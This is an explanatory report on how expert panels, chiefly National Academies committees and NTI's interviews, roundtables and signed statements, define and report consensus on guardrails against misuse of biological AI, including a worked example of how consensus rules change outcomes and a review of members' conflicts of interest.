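# How expert panels reach and weight consensus on guardrails for biological AI

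## What these panels decide and what their reports mean by consensus

Expert panels on biological AI advise governments, companies and research funders on how to keep AI from helping people cause harm with biology. Biological AI means any AI that can help with biological work, from the general models behind chatbots to specialised programs that design proteins. The panels mostly discuss guardrails, which are technical, access or legal measures against the misuse of a model or of what someone designs with it. A panel may have to decide which guardrails are worth having, which models they should cover and who should put them in place. Panels often report their answers as a consensus, which can mean quite different kinds of agreement.

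### Two kinds of biological AI

Most discussions start from the distinction between large language models (LLMs) and biological design tools that Sandbrink (2023) set out in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. An LLM is a general AI model trained mainly on text. A biological design tool, a term Sandbrink introduced, is trained on biological data and helps its user design proteins or other biological parts. Sandbrink argued that LLMs mainly widen access by explaining existing knowledge to people who lack the training to find or use it, while design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that a skilled user could do.

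Sandbrink put the two claims into a two-by-two table. With neither kind of AI, only a few experts can cause large-scale harm. With LLMs alone, more people can cause harm on that scale. With design tools alone, the same few experts can cause greater harm than before. With both, many people can cause that greater harm. Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative at the time and asked for studies of uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with AI than with the other resources they already have.

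Researchers have since run such studies, with mixed results. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review a randomised trial with 153 participants in which LLMs from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The claim about access therefore has better support for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work, though the laboratory trial used models well behind today's, and some researchers think it understates the risk. The claim about the ceiling is still largely a forecast, since Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which anyone used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed the design in a laboratory.

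The two kinds of AI are also getting harder to tell apart. An AI agent is a system, usually built on an LLM, that plans a task and runs other software to carry it out, and that software can include design tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, discusses this combination. An agent can choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs and explain its outputs, so using the tool takes much less expertise than it used to. A panel that looks at only one kind of AI will miss this combination. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, for instance, that the US National Academies' 2025 report on AI in the life sciences dealt mainly with design tools and largely left out general-purpose models.

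### The guardrails, stage by stage

In its *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, arranged the guardrail options by stage of a model's life cycle.

The first guardrail is control of training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the model further, so this kind of filtering slows misuse but does not rule it out.

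Developers can also build safeguards into the model itself, such as having a chatbot refuse to help with a biological weapon. Refusals work poorly for biological design tools because users mostly enter sequences or structures, which don't state the user's purpose.

Evaluation before release comes next. A developer might give one group of novices the new model and another group only the internet. Both groups would try the same harmless stand-in task, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and the developer would compare the results. If the group with the model does much better, the developer has a reason to add safeguards or delay the release.

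Managed access means giving users different levels of access according to who they are and what they need. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its protein design tool. The approach depends on the developer keeping the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, private. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't withdraw access or see what people do with the model.

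Where the developer does keep control, it can monitor use. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 taxonomy of safeguards includes, for example, a system that identifies users who keep probing for weapons-related information, even when no single question would trip a filter. This is difficult because a legitimate virologist may ask much the same questions.

Synthesis screening happens outside the model. Companies that make DNA or RNA to order check who the customer is and whether the sequence looks dangerous. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how screening began as a voluntary industry practice and became a matter for government in the United States, with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Under a US policy of 5 November 2026, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers,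 which must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence). The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan object in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals.

These guardrails are at very different stages of development, and a panel's wording can hide that. Monitoring is common practice for LLMs, but the Forum's taxonomy lists it as only theoretical for biological tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. A panel that endorses "monitoring" without naming the kind of model is endorsing both a working practice and a research idea.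 Any attempt to rank guardrails against each other has the same problem.

### Why anyone asks a panel

Attacks are too rare to yield a useful rate, so nobody can look up how often the harm occurs or how much each measure reduces it, as a government would in a better-documented field. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades the evidence for several kinds of AI risk, describes real-world exposure to catastrophic risks as limited, with evidence mainly from capability tests and expert assessments.

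Some of the existing evidence is secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, relevant data are often classified, especially when states are the users, and evaluators sometimes withhold results. They do so because true information about how to cause harm can help someone cause it, which specialists call an information hazard. Research also faces legal limits because a realistic study of whether AI helps people make weapons could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-in tasks and then have to argue about how far the results apply to real weapons.

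Companies have to decide on safeguards before the evidence is settled. In 2025 OpenAI switched on its stronger biological safeguards for two systems as a "precautionary approach", while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger. Anthropic did much the same with its model Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. In both cases, the company that had built the model judged how much doubt was too much. A panel moves that kind of judgement to a wider group, most of whom do not sell the product.

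The National Academies, which advise the US government, have a booklet for new committee members, revised in 2005 and included in a US Environmental Protection Agency collection, *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). The booklet says that members' collective experience and reasoned judgement become crucial where data are incomplete. The Academies therefore ask committees on risk to separate conclusions based on evidence from those based on informed judgement, and to state their assumptions. Much of what committees conclude about biological AI will be based on judgement.

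Organisers have four main ways of collecting it:

- An appointed committee hears testimony, reads the research and writes a single text for which all its members answer.
- In interviews and roundtables, a project team questions experts one at a time or in groups and then writes up the findings itself.
- In a Delphi process, experts answer repeated survey rounds separately, see the group's results after each round and may revise their answers.
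- A probability survey asks each expert how likely some stated event is, sometimes on the assumption that a particular guardrail is in place.

Many projects fall somewhere in between. For *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from a Harvard project on the security risks of AI and biotechnology, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) consulted scholars, officials and company leaders and took advice from a core group of nine. In the acknowledgements, they thank the nine for their time and ideas and credit several with writing parts of the report. The nine contributed a good deal, but that doesn't mean they all endorsed every recommendation.

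### What "consensus" can mean

Consensus often means that most members gave the same answer, which is the usual sense in Delphi studies. A 2025 review of 287 such studies, *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, found that 81% defined it as a percentage of the panel in agreement, most often with a cut-off between 70% and 80%. Some studies count only identical ratings as agreement, while others combine neighbouring points on the scale. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a 2023 review, also distinguishes agreement with a statement from agreement among members, which a panel can reach even by unanimously rejecting a guardrail.

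Consensus can also mean that no member objected to the text. Standards bodies use a version of this definition, reproduced in Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013), that requires "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". National Academies committees work in a similar way. The full committee signs off on the draft, most committees end up unanimous, and a member who still disagrees may publish a dissent. The booklet in the EPA collection warns that a committee can reach unanimity by cutting its conclusions back until they are of little use, and that it may do better to explain why its members disagree. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a committee has cut back its conclusions to reach agreement, because under the National Academies' *principles and practices that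 guide our work* all drafts and review documents stay confidential even after publication.

A Consensus Study Report from the National Academies presents the "evidence-based consensus" of its authoring committee, according to the front matter of *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017). Workshop proceedings from the same publisher can look similar, but the opinions in them belong to individual speakers and are not endorsed by the National Academies.

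Finally, the authors may report a middle value, usually the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. A median is a natural summary of a probability survey, but it isn't evidence of agreement on its own, because any set of numbers has one, however much the experts disagree. Careful authors add a measure of spread, such as the range that holds the middle half of the answers.

No authority has settled which usage is right. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, a 2020 overview, cites one review that found 11 different statistical definitions of consensus. The reporting guideline *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* states that there is no gold standard. It asks authors to define consensus in advance and explain their definition, and it suggests that a panel may want a higher level of agreement where a mistake could do severe harm.

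The choice of consensus rule can greatly affect the result, as an invented example shows. Ten experts rate three proposals from 1 (reject) to 9 (fully support). A rating of 7 or more counts as agreement, and anyone who rates a proposal 3 or below will object to a text that contains it. The majority rule requires 75% of the panel to agree, so at least eight of the ten experts must do so.

| Proposal | Ratings | Members who agree | Members who object | Median |
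|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the most capable design tools only to verified researchers | 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Require LLM developers to report suspicious accounts | 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep human viruses out of all training data | 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The proposal on verified researchers passes the majority rule but fails the test of no objection. A measure of spread would not reveal the two opponents either, since the middle half of the ratings runs only from 7 to 8. The proposal on reporting suspicious accounts fails the majority rule because hardly anyone supports it strongly. But nobody dislikes it enough to object, so a committee could include it in a unanimous report. On training data the panel is evenly split between support and opposition, and the median of 5 looks like mild indifference even though no member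 is indifferent.

The chair could also save the proposal on verified researchers by changing its wording. If the panel asks developers only to "consider limits on access", the two opponents may well not object. The proposal would then pass the test of no objection without anyone changing their mind, and the eight members who wanted a rule would have endorsed only a suggestion. In another case, the two opponents might be the only members who build design tools. They would still have two votes in ten under a percentage rule, but under the standards bodies' definition they are arguably an important part of the interests concerned, so their opposition alone could stop the panel from claiming a consensus.

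## Setting the question and appointing the panel

A sponsor and a host institution first have to agree on what to ask the panel, usually before they choose its members. The wording of the question can determine much of the answer.

### Choices that can decide the answer

The sponsor has to say which models are in scope. A panel on biological design tools will spend most of its time on how severe the worst harm could be, and a panel on LLMs will spend more of its time on who could gain access to dangerous capabilities. Readers may apply either panel's answer to biological AI as a whole, even though it may be right only for the models that panel studied.

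The choice of harms can also change a panel's findings. Suppose a design tool could help someone poison a few dozen people but not start an epidemic. A panel asked only about epidemics would report that the tool adds no danger, while a panel asked about deliberate harm of any size would report that it does.

Uplift also depends on the baseline, meaning what the panel compares AI with. Suppose that, on a harmless stand-in task, 20 of 100 novices succeed with no help, 50 succeed with the internet and textbooks, and 60 succeed when they also have a new AI model. That is three times the success rate with no help, but only a fifth higher than the rate with the internet and textbooks. If 58 already succeeded with last year's model, the new one adds almost nothing. A panel that always compared a model with its predecessor could approve every release for years while the models' advantage over the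 internet kept growing.

The time horizon matters because a panel can largely establish by testing what a tool can do today, but can only forecast what one will do in five years. If the panel considers only today's tools, its report may be accurate on publication but out of date within months, while looking further ahead means relying on guesses that critics can dismiss.

The sponsor also decides whether to ask for facts, for policy or for both. Evidence can show what a tool does, but whether developers should restrict it depends partly on how much lost research the panel would accept for a given cut in risk. That is a value judgement, and a panel can hardly recommend a guardrail without making one. The National Academies promise in their current principles to avoid projects that would require value judgements, but in their guidelines for reviewers they allow some and ask committees to acknowledge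 any conclusion that depends mainly on such judgements.

### How the 2025 study got its question

All of these choices came up in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The report originated in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, in which President Biden gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to contract with the Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity. The study was to assess how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, examine the security implications of training AI on the government's biological data, and make recommendations.

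The same part of the order assigned the question closest to guardrails to the Department of Homeland Security. Biden gave the Secretary 180 days to report on the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The report was to include recommendations for regulating or overseeing AI models, including guardrails, and the Secretary was to consult private AI laboratories.

The scope changed when the Academies turned the order into a statement of task, the formal wording of what a committee must answer, and again when the committee interpreted that statement.

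| Choice | Executive order | Statement of task | Committee's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | AI, including generative models trained on biological data | The same | Tools trained on biological data; general-purpose LLMs only as possible future interfaces to them |
| Harms | Biosecurity risks | Transmissible threats with epidemic or pandemic consequences | The same, plus threats on a local scale |
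| Baseline | None stated | None stated | What the tools "uniquely enable" |
| Horizon | None stated | Recommendations for the near and middle term | Present tools, with a plan for watching later ones |

The limit to epidemics and pandemics appears in the National Academies' published statement of task but not in the order. It excludes a good deal, including attacks like those of 2001 with anthrax, which does not readily spread from person to person. In their preface, the committee's co-chairs recall the 2001 attacks as a reminder that people can misuse biological agents.

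The committee decided to consider local harms as well as epidemics. The clearest present capability it found was in designing toxins, where it expected any harm to stay local. If it had considered only epidemics, it would have had no reason to report that finding, and its account of today's tools would have been more reassuring.

The 2025 committee narrowed its study by leaving out general-purpose LLMs, although its task had referred to AI in general. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which does cover LLMs, concludes that they can now give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the engineering of a pathogen. Models improved a great deal in the sixteen months between the two reports, so scope can't explain the whole difference in their conclusions. But the 2025 committee had ruled out the question of what LLMs could do before it heard any evidence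 on it.

The committee used existing methods as its baseline and called what AI tools add to them ∆AI. It counted faster, better-guided design as uplift, although a strict reading of "uniquely" would exclude anything a good laboratory could already do more slowly. The committee worked without classified information and described its report as a technical assessment of capabilities, not a threat assessment, so it had little basis for saying how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

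The Department of Defense sponsored the study, and the committee thanked it for "guidance in forming the scope". Academies staff and board members normally work out the task with the sponsor, who has no control over the study once the task and budget are final, according to the older Academies booklets in the EPA collection. A sponsor therefore has most of its influence at the start, though under the Academies' current principles any substantive change to a project needs the agreement of every sponsor.

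Reviewers then check that the committee's report answers the whole task as worded and does not go beyond it. The older review guidelines also told committees to avoid recommending reorganisations or bigger budgets for government agencies unless the task called for them. A panel that isn't asked whether biological AI needs a new regulator will therefore find it hard to propose one.

### Choosing members and checking their interests

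Academies staff collect suggestions from many sources and put together a list of nominees. Sponsors may suggest names but do not choose the members. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, and the public then has 20 days to comment on it, as the National Academies explain in *Provide Comments on a Project*. Members disclose their interests in writing and discuss them with one another in a closed session at the first meeting. Appointments become final only after this discussion. Members are unpaid and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

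The 2025 committee had twelve members, within the usual range of about ten to twenty. The National Academies list seven as affiliated with universities and three with companies (Ginkgo Bioworks, Microsoft and Avidity Biosciences). Of the other two, one worked at a Department of Energy genome institute and the other for a contractor at a government high-containment laboratory. A thirteenth member, Regina Barzilay, resigned on 1 October 2024, the day of the last public evidence session. The Academies did not state a reason in their notice.

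Counting members by main employer understates the panel's commercial ties. According to the biographies that the National Academies published with the report, one of the seven university members also worked for Google DeepMind, where she led evaluations of LLMs for chemical, biological and similar risks. Another was a consultant to Microsoft on data privacy, and a third had spent ten days as an expert participant for OpenAI. Including these three, six of the twelve members had a current or recent tie to an AI or biotechnology company. The number is higher if past jobs and research awards are included.

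Some members also had an intellectual stake in the framework the committee used to assess risks, which came from a 2018 Academies report on synthetic biology. One co-chair had chaired that study, and two other members had worked on it. They knew the framework well but were less likely than newcomers to ask whether it still suited the subject.

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025) bars anyone from serving on a committee if they have a financial interest that its work could "directly and predictably" affect. It also bars anyone whose spouse, partner or dependent child has such an interest, and anyone who currently works for, or is a paid adviser to, an organisation that has one. Diversified funds don't count, nor do investments worth less than $15,000, but income of any amount does. The Academies can make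 an exception if they can't find anyone available who has the same expertise and no conflict, but they must then disclose the conflict publicly.

Members must also disclose ties from the past five years that are not conflicts of interest, including unpaid advice to an affected company and work for organisations that have taken a public position on a central issue. Strong opinions do not disqualify anyone who is open to changing them, though the Academies may add members with contrasting views.

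Since 2017 the National Academies have disclosed committee members' conflicts of interest in the reports themselves, a change covered in The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. Their 2017 report on the selection of dietary guidelines committees, for example, has an appendix disclosing conflicts. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* has no such appendix, so the Academies presumably judged that none of its committee members, including those who worked for Ginkgo and Microsoft, had a disqualifying conflict.

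The scope may have helped limit conflicts of interest. Four of the twelve had ties to Microsoft, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, all of which supply general-purpose LLMs, and a study of guardrails for LLMs could have affected those companies much more directly. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the scope for this reason. But a panel's organisers can't judge conflicts until they have settled the question, and they have to check again if it changes.

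The rules' effectiveness also depends on how well the Academies apply them. In 2021 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained about a 14-member committee that had studied what drug makers charge. POGO (2021) counted two members with disclosed conflicts and seven more with undisclosed ties, together a majority. It added that the Academies themselves had taken millions of dollars from drug companies.

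### Meetings, reviewers and dissent

The committee heard from its sponsors on 21 June 2024, when officials from the National Security Council and the Department of Defense asked in open session for a balanced account of benefits and risks. According to the agenda from the National Academies (2024), the members then closed the meeting and spent half an hour on the report's outline and topics. A committee needs some outline to know whom to invite to its evidence sessions, which began in August, but this one was choosing its topics right after hearing from the study's funders.

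The National Academies list 21 speakers at the public sessions in August, September and October. They included John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on severe risks from AI. The sessions covered design tools, how pathogens cause disease, the security of biological data, countermeasures and computing. No session's announced subject was managed access or safeguards built into models.

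Committees gather evidence mostly in public and deliberate in private. The Academies publish a short notice of each closed meeting that lists the topics and who attended, but not what anyone said. Keeping the discussion private protects members from pressure by sponsors and employers.

Nine outside experts from universities, government research bodies, companies and think tanks reviewed the draft, though one of them also sat on one of the three Academies boards connected with the study. The committee received their comments without names and had to consider them, and two other scientists judged whether it had done so properly. The Academies ask reviewers to assess whether the evidence and arguments are sound. The reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions, and they did not see the final version. The list of reviewers therefore shows that the committee had to answer serious criticism,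 but not that the reviewers supported its consensus.

The older review guidelines allow a dissenting member up to 5,000 words, printed as an appendix. The dissenter may not misrepresent the majority or raise issues outside the committee's task, so a member can't use a dissent to argue that the Academies asked the wrong question. The 2025 report has no dissent.

### What the committee concluded

The committee examined three harmful uses of biological design tools. The National Academies summary sets out its conclusions:

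- Designing toxins and other simple biomolecules: available tools can do this, and some designs may escape synthesis screening. The harm would probably be local.
- Making an existing pathogen more virulent: tools may be able to model particular features related to virulence, but data are scarce and the biology is too complex for them to do much more.
- Designing a new virus from scratch: no available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one. A tool that could would bring the largest increase in epidemic risk.

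In each case someone would still have to make the design in a laboratory, and the committee found that AI tools do not necessarily make that step easier. The committee was judging the tools of 2024 and early 2025, and later research has tested some of its judgements.

Only one of the seven recommendations deals directly with the misuse of AI tools. In it, the committee asked the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, which was then the government's centre for testing AI models, to develop an "if-then" strategy. If researchers assemble a certain kind of dataset, evaluators check whether models have gained the matching ability, and if they have, officials look for signs of misuse. The committee wanted thresholds that would trigger a risk assessment and mitigation, but left the agencies to set them.

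The other six recommendations are mostly about benefits and data. The committee asked agencies to fund research on infectious agents, disease surveillance and AI-designed countermeasures, and to prepare a public–private partnership for emergencies. It also asked the government to build and maintain biological datasets for AI, many of them public. The committee called for more research on synthesis screening as well, but in a conclusion rather than a recommendation. The headline of the Academies' news release begins "AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity" and then mentions the need for monitoring and mitigation. A week after publication, one member wrote on The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biology is "neither so dire nor so utopian".

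In its seven recommendations, the committee does not ask developers to restrict access, filter training data or make models refuse requests. Readers will therefore learn little about which guardrails experts support, but the omission is not evidence of a consensus against them. The committee wrote the balanced account of AI's benefits and risks that its sponsors had requested.

### The newer committee

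The National Academies have since begun a second study, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence* (project CHPP-LSB-25-04). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, sponsors it. The statement of task centres on medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs, and explicitly includes LLMs among the models the committee will consider. Unlike the first study, this one is not limited to epidemic-scale threats.

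This time the task also includes guardrails. The committee is to recommend ways to manage the risks from AI models and biological data, including guidance for developers on preventing misuse, and to look for gaps in oversight. Its report will be addressed to those who fund and develop countermeasures. This audience may affect which guardrails get attention, because these readers can put conditions on grants and on their own tools but have little control over general chatbots.

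The biographies from the National Academies show a larger and much more international committee, with a similar mix of sectors.

| Main affiliation | 2025 report | Newer study |
|---|---|---|
| University | 7 | 9 |
| Company | 3 | 4 |
| Government laboratory or contractor | 2 | 0 |
| Research institute or foundation | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 15 |
| Based outside the United States | 1 | 6 |

Several members work on guardrails directly. Samantha Arnett investigates possible misuse of OpenAI's systems for weapons, and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft has led research on how protein design tools can weaken synthesis screening. They know a great deal about the safeguards the committee may recommend, and their employers might have to adopt them.

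The new subject makes other interests relevant. The chair, Ann Arvin, owns stock in Vir Biotechnology, where she was a senior executive until 2024. Another member, Elizabeth Cameron, works on a contract with CEPI, the sponsor. The Academies disclose both facts. Their rule on independence from sponsors covers a sponsor's employees, officers and trustees but does not mention contractors, so the Academies must judge such cases under their general conflict-of-interest rules.

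Two members of the panel also had roles in the first study. Arvin chaired the Academies' Board on Life Sciences when it helped to oversee the 2025 report, and Nancy Connell was on the study's staff. They will know what the first committee left out, but an organiser who wanted an independent check on the first report would look for people who had no part in it.

### Independence, speed and practical knowledge

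The procedure's main strength is that sponsors can't edit the report. The Department of Defense helped set the question, but it could not choose the members, sit in on their deliberations or ask for changes to the text. Outside reviewers then tested whether the evidence supported the conclusions. A report that a department writes itself, as Homeland Security had to under the same executive order, has none of these protections, even if the department consults many experts.

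This process is slow. The Academies published the report in March 2025, more than sixteen months after the order and five months after the last public evidence session. By then President Trump had revoked the order, as the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes. The second study has been no quicker. In February 2026 the National Academies still described its committee as "in formation", and in November the work was still under way.

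The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a July 2026 White House policy on high-risk biological research and the synthesis screening policy of that November. The screening policy does not necessarily put duties on the developers of design tools. The second committee could still influence what those developers have to do, but it will be advising on a system that is already partly built.

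Delay is especially damaging to findings about what tools can do today, because they go out of date quickly and the Academies do not revise old reports when the science changes. Advice on which datasets and capabilities to watch lasts longer, which is a good argument for the if-then strategy. A sponsor that needs a current answer on capabilities would do better to order tests and keep the committee for questions that will still matter in two years.

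Commercial ties are harder to judge because many of the people who know how well a guardrail works have built or run one, usually for a company. If they sit on the panel, it may be lenient toward their employers without anyone intending it, and closed meetings make that hard for outsiders to detect. Excluding them avoids this obvious source of bias, but the panel may then recommend measures that can't work. At least one survey panel on biological AI has had no AI experts.

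Disclosure helps, but readers learn only that a tie exists. An organiser can also match people's roles to the question. Company experts are well placed to help a committee decide what a model can do, and other members can check their claims against published tests. When the question is whether their employers should face a new rule, the organiser can call them as witnesses instead. The 2025 committee heard Jumper and Horvitz as witnesses, in open session and without a say in the conclusions. But witnesses are absent when the members draft, so they can't point out that a proposed safeguard would fail.

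## Interviews, roundtables and signed statements

Most outside advice on biological AI comes from a simpler process than a National Academies study. An organisation invites experts to an interview or a meeting, its staff take notes, and a few authors turn the notes into a report. The experts supply many of the ideas, but the authors decide which ones to include and how much agreement to claim for them.

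The interviews are usually semi-structured. The interviewer starts from a fixed list of questions and follows up whatever seems useful, so different experts end up discussing different things. At meetings, organisers often apply the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The authors then group their notes into themes and describe the support for each, typically with "many", "several" or "participants agreed". Some organisers send the draft back to the experts before publishing it.

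### Following one idea into print

For the NTI paper *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 people about limiting the misuse of biological design tools. They then refined their preliminary findings at a workshop with the interviewees and some additional experts, and received comments on drafts from a few experts. They recommended seven pilot projects, including screening systems for design tools, a hosting platform with controlled access and a written framework for managed access, but wrote that their synthesis and recommendations "do not reflect a consensus of this group".

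One of the seven projects concerns metadata that records what someone entered into a design tool, which edits they made and in what order. The tool would attach this record to the finished design as a signed digital certificate. A DNA supplier could then consult it when a customer ordered a sequence the supplier didn't recognise.

Carter and colleagues present built-in guardrails as ideas from their discussions with experts. They report that participants were "broadly supportive" of standards for collecting metadata, and that several thought it could also be used to track and credit designs. Carter and colleagues recommend a trial with tool developers and DNA suppliers to check, among other things, whether users could disguise their purpose.

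The authors don't say who first suggested metadata, how many interviewees discussed it or whether anyone objected. If the interviewers raised it with eight of 20 people and seven liked it, "broadly supportive" would fairly describe those eight, but a reader could easily think it meant most of the 20.

NTI began acting on the idea before the report was published. Its working group on design tools met in September 2024, two months before publication, and Nikki Teran, a consultant who wrote NTI's account of the meeting, noted that a project on metadata standards was already under way. NTI has since produced a standard, according to Jaime Yassif, an NTI vice president and co-author of the report. Because NTI gathered the judgements, wrote the recommendation and carried it out itself, the existence of the standard is not further evidence that experts support it.

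Another of the seven projects would test whether leaving virus and toxin data out of training makes design tools safer. Many of the experts doubted that it would, because developers build these tools to handle unfamiliar cases and the tools might make up for the missing data. At least one thought such a study should be done in a private or classified setting, since the results could point people towards misuse. Carter and colleagues recommended the pilot anyway because they thought enough uncertainty remained to justify it, and they report both the doubts and their reason in the main text.

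The summaries left out these doubts. The executive summary and Carter and Wheeler's web summary state only that excluding the data "might prevent" dangerous designs. The web summary also omits the warning that the recommendations were not a consensus. A year later, *Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) listed curated training data, a measure many interviewees had doubted, among the safeguards that NTI "advocates".

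### NTI's working groups, scans and joint statement

NTI held two working-group meetings in autumn 2024, with more than 50 experts in total. Besides the metadata project, the group on design tools called for work on screening by a protein's structure or likely function, because checking for similarity to known sequences can miss new designs. The other group wanted regular scanning for new technology, standardised tests of AI models and a clear overall account of the risks. Teran writes that the group "emphasized" one point and "stressed" another. She gives no counts or names, so readers can't tell how many of the experts cared about each point.

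Teran later wrote two surveys of the technology for NTI. For *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026) she consulted 21 experts in late 2025 and set out predictions for up to five years ahead. She mostly described trends, but one section covered questions on which the experts disagreed. Some thought that AI models of DNA were revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. Some expected the big AI companies to keep up their voluntary safeguards, and others were very pessimistic. An organiser can use a list like this to decide what to ask next, but it gives no counts, so the organiser can't tell whether the experts were evenly split or only one dissented.

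In the next edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan: Spring 2026* (2026), Teran does not say how many experts she interviewed. "Multiple experts" wanted the field to settle its risk tolerances and red lines, because test results can't guide policy until someone has decided how much risk is too much. The interviews ended on 1 April, and Teran described the period as one of steady, incremental progress in biological tools. After Anthropic and OpenAI released major new LLMs later that month, she added a postscript on "step-changes" in what such models can do.

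The scans and working groups belong to the AIxBio Global Forum, an international group of more than 25 experts convened by NTI, which had recommended creating such a body in a 2023 report. After the first meeting, in April 2024, NTI reported that participants "voiced support" for the forum. Their support was to be expected, because they had accepted an invitation to help set it up. The idea came up again after a 2025 NTI exercise in Munich, in which senior leaders worked through a fictional AI-assisted pandemic. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran made four recommendations in their own name, including that international partners work through a global platform.

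The clearest evidence of agreement in NTI's work is the Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, published in 2025. It now has 43 signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark. They warn that AI could make biological attacks easier and more harmful, and weaken defences such as synthesis screening. They all signed the same public text, though not on behalf of their employers. The 43 signatures can't be turned into a percentage of experts, because nobody knows how many people declined to sign and NTI still invites others to add their names.

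The 43 signatories call on governments, companies and others to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches", without choosing any particular guardrail. NTI gives more specific advice in its news release, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It recommends investment in guardrails, grant conditions that take biosecurity into account, and government promotion of good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. NTI makes these recommendations, including the one on regulations, in its own name and not on behalf of the signatories.

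### Four other meetings

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held a roundtable in Washington with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks and funded the event. More than 50 experts attended. The organisers' report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), ends with five policy options: rapid testing of AI models, research on uplift, stronger synthesis screening, managed access and better coordination within government. The report says that no participant necessarily endorses any of them.

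The report varies in how strongly it describes agreement. In one passage, "several attendees gravitated towards" layered defences, meaning safeguards at several points so that one can fail without disaster. In the executive summary, experts "converged" on them. The organisers had also sent out three background papers by their own staff. In one of these, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute argued that governments and companies would need to test models for misuse routinely, and the report's second finding is that testing lags behind the models. The experts may well have thought so already, but a reader can't tell how much the briefing influenced them.

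RAND, a research institute, and NTI brought together about 25 experts in Paris in early 2025. They sent questionnaires beforehand and held sessions on risk thresholds, research priorities and collaboration. RAND's summary, *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, lists eight proposed actions, including international standards and investment in measuring risk. It also reports "strong support" for if-then thresholds, which the National Academies committee recommended that year. The organisers could easily have counted opinions from the questionnaires, but the summary doesn't report how many experts held each view.

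Participants had more control over the text in Trieste in February 2024, when the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, tested a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. The 38 participants, from 32 countries, discussed and edited a draft report at the meeting and accepted a preliminary version as an accurate record. The organisers write in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* that participants "informally endorsed" the report and that nobody tried to formulate recommendations.

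The Trieste participants endorsed the report as a record of what people had said, which did not require them all to agree with it. The report could therefore include contradictory suggestions, such as that AI could narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries and that it could widen it. A note explains that the first suggestion came from a discussion that had left out the cost of adopting and maintaining AI tools. A text that everyone had to agree with would probably have omitted one of the two suggestions, or the note.

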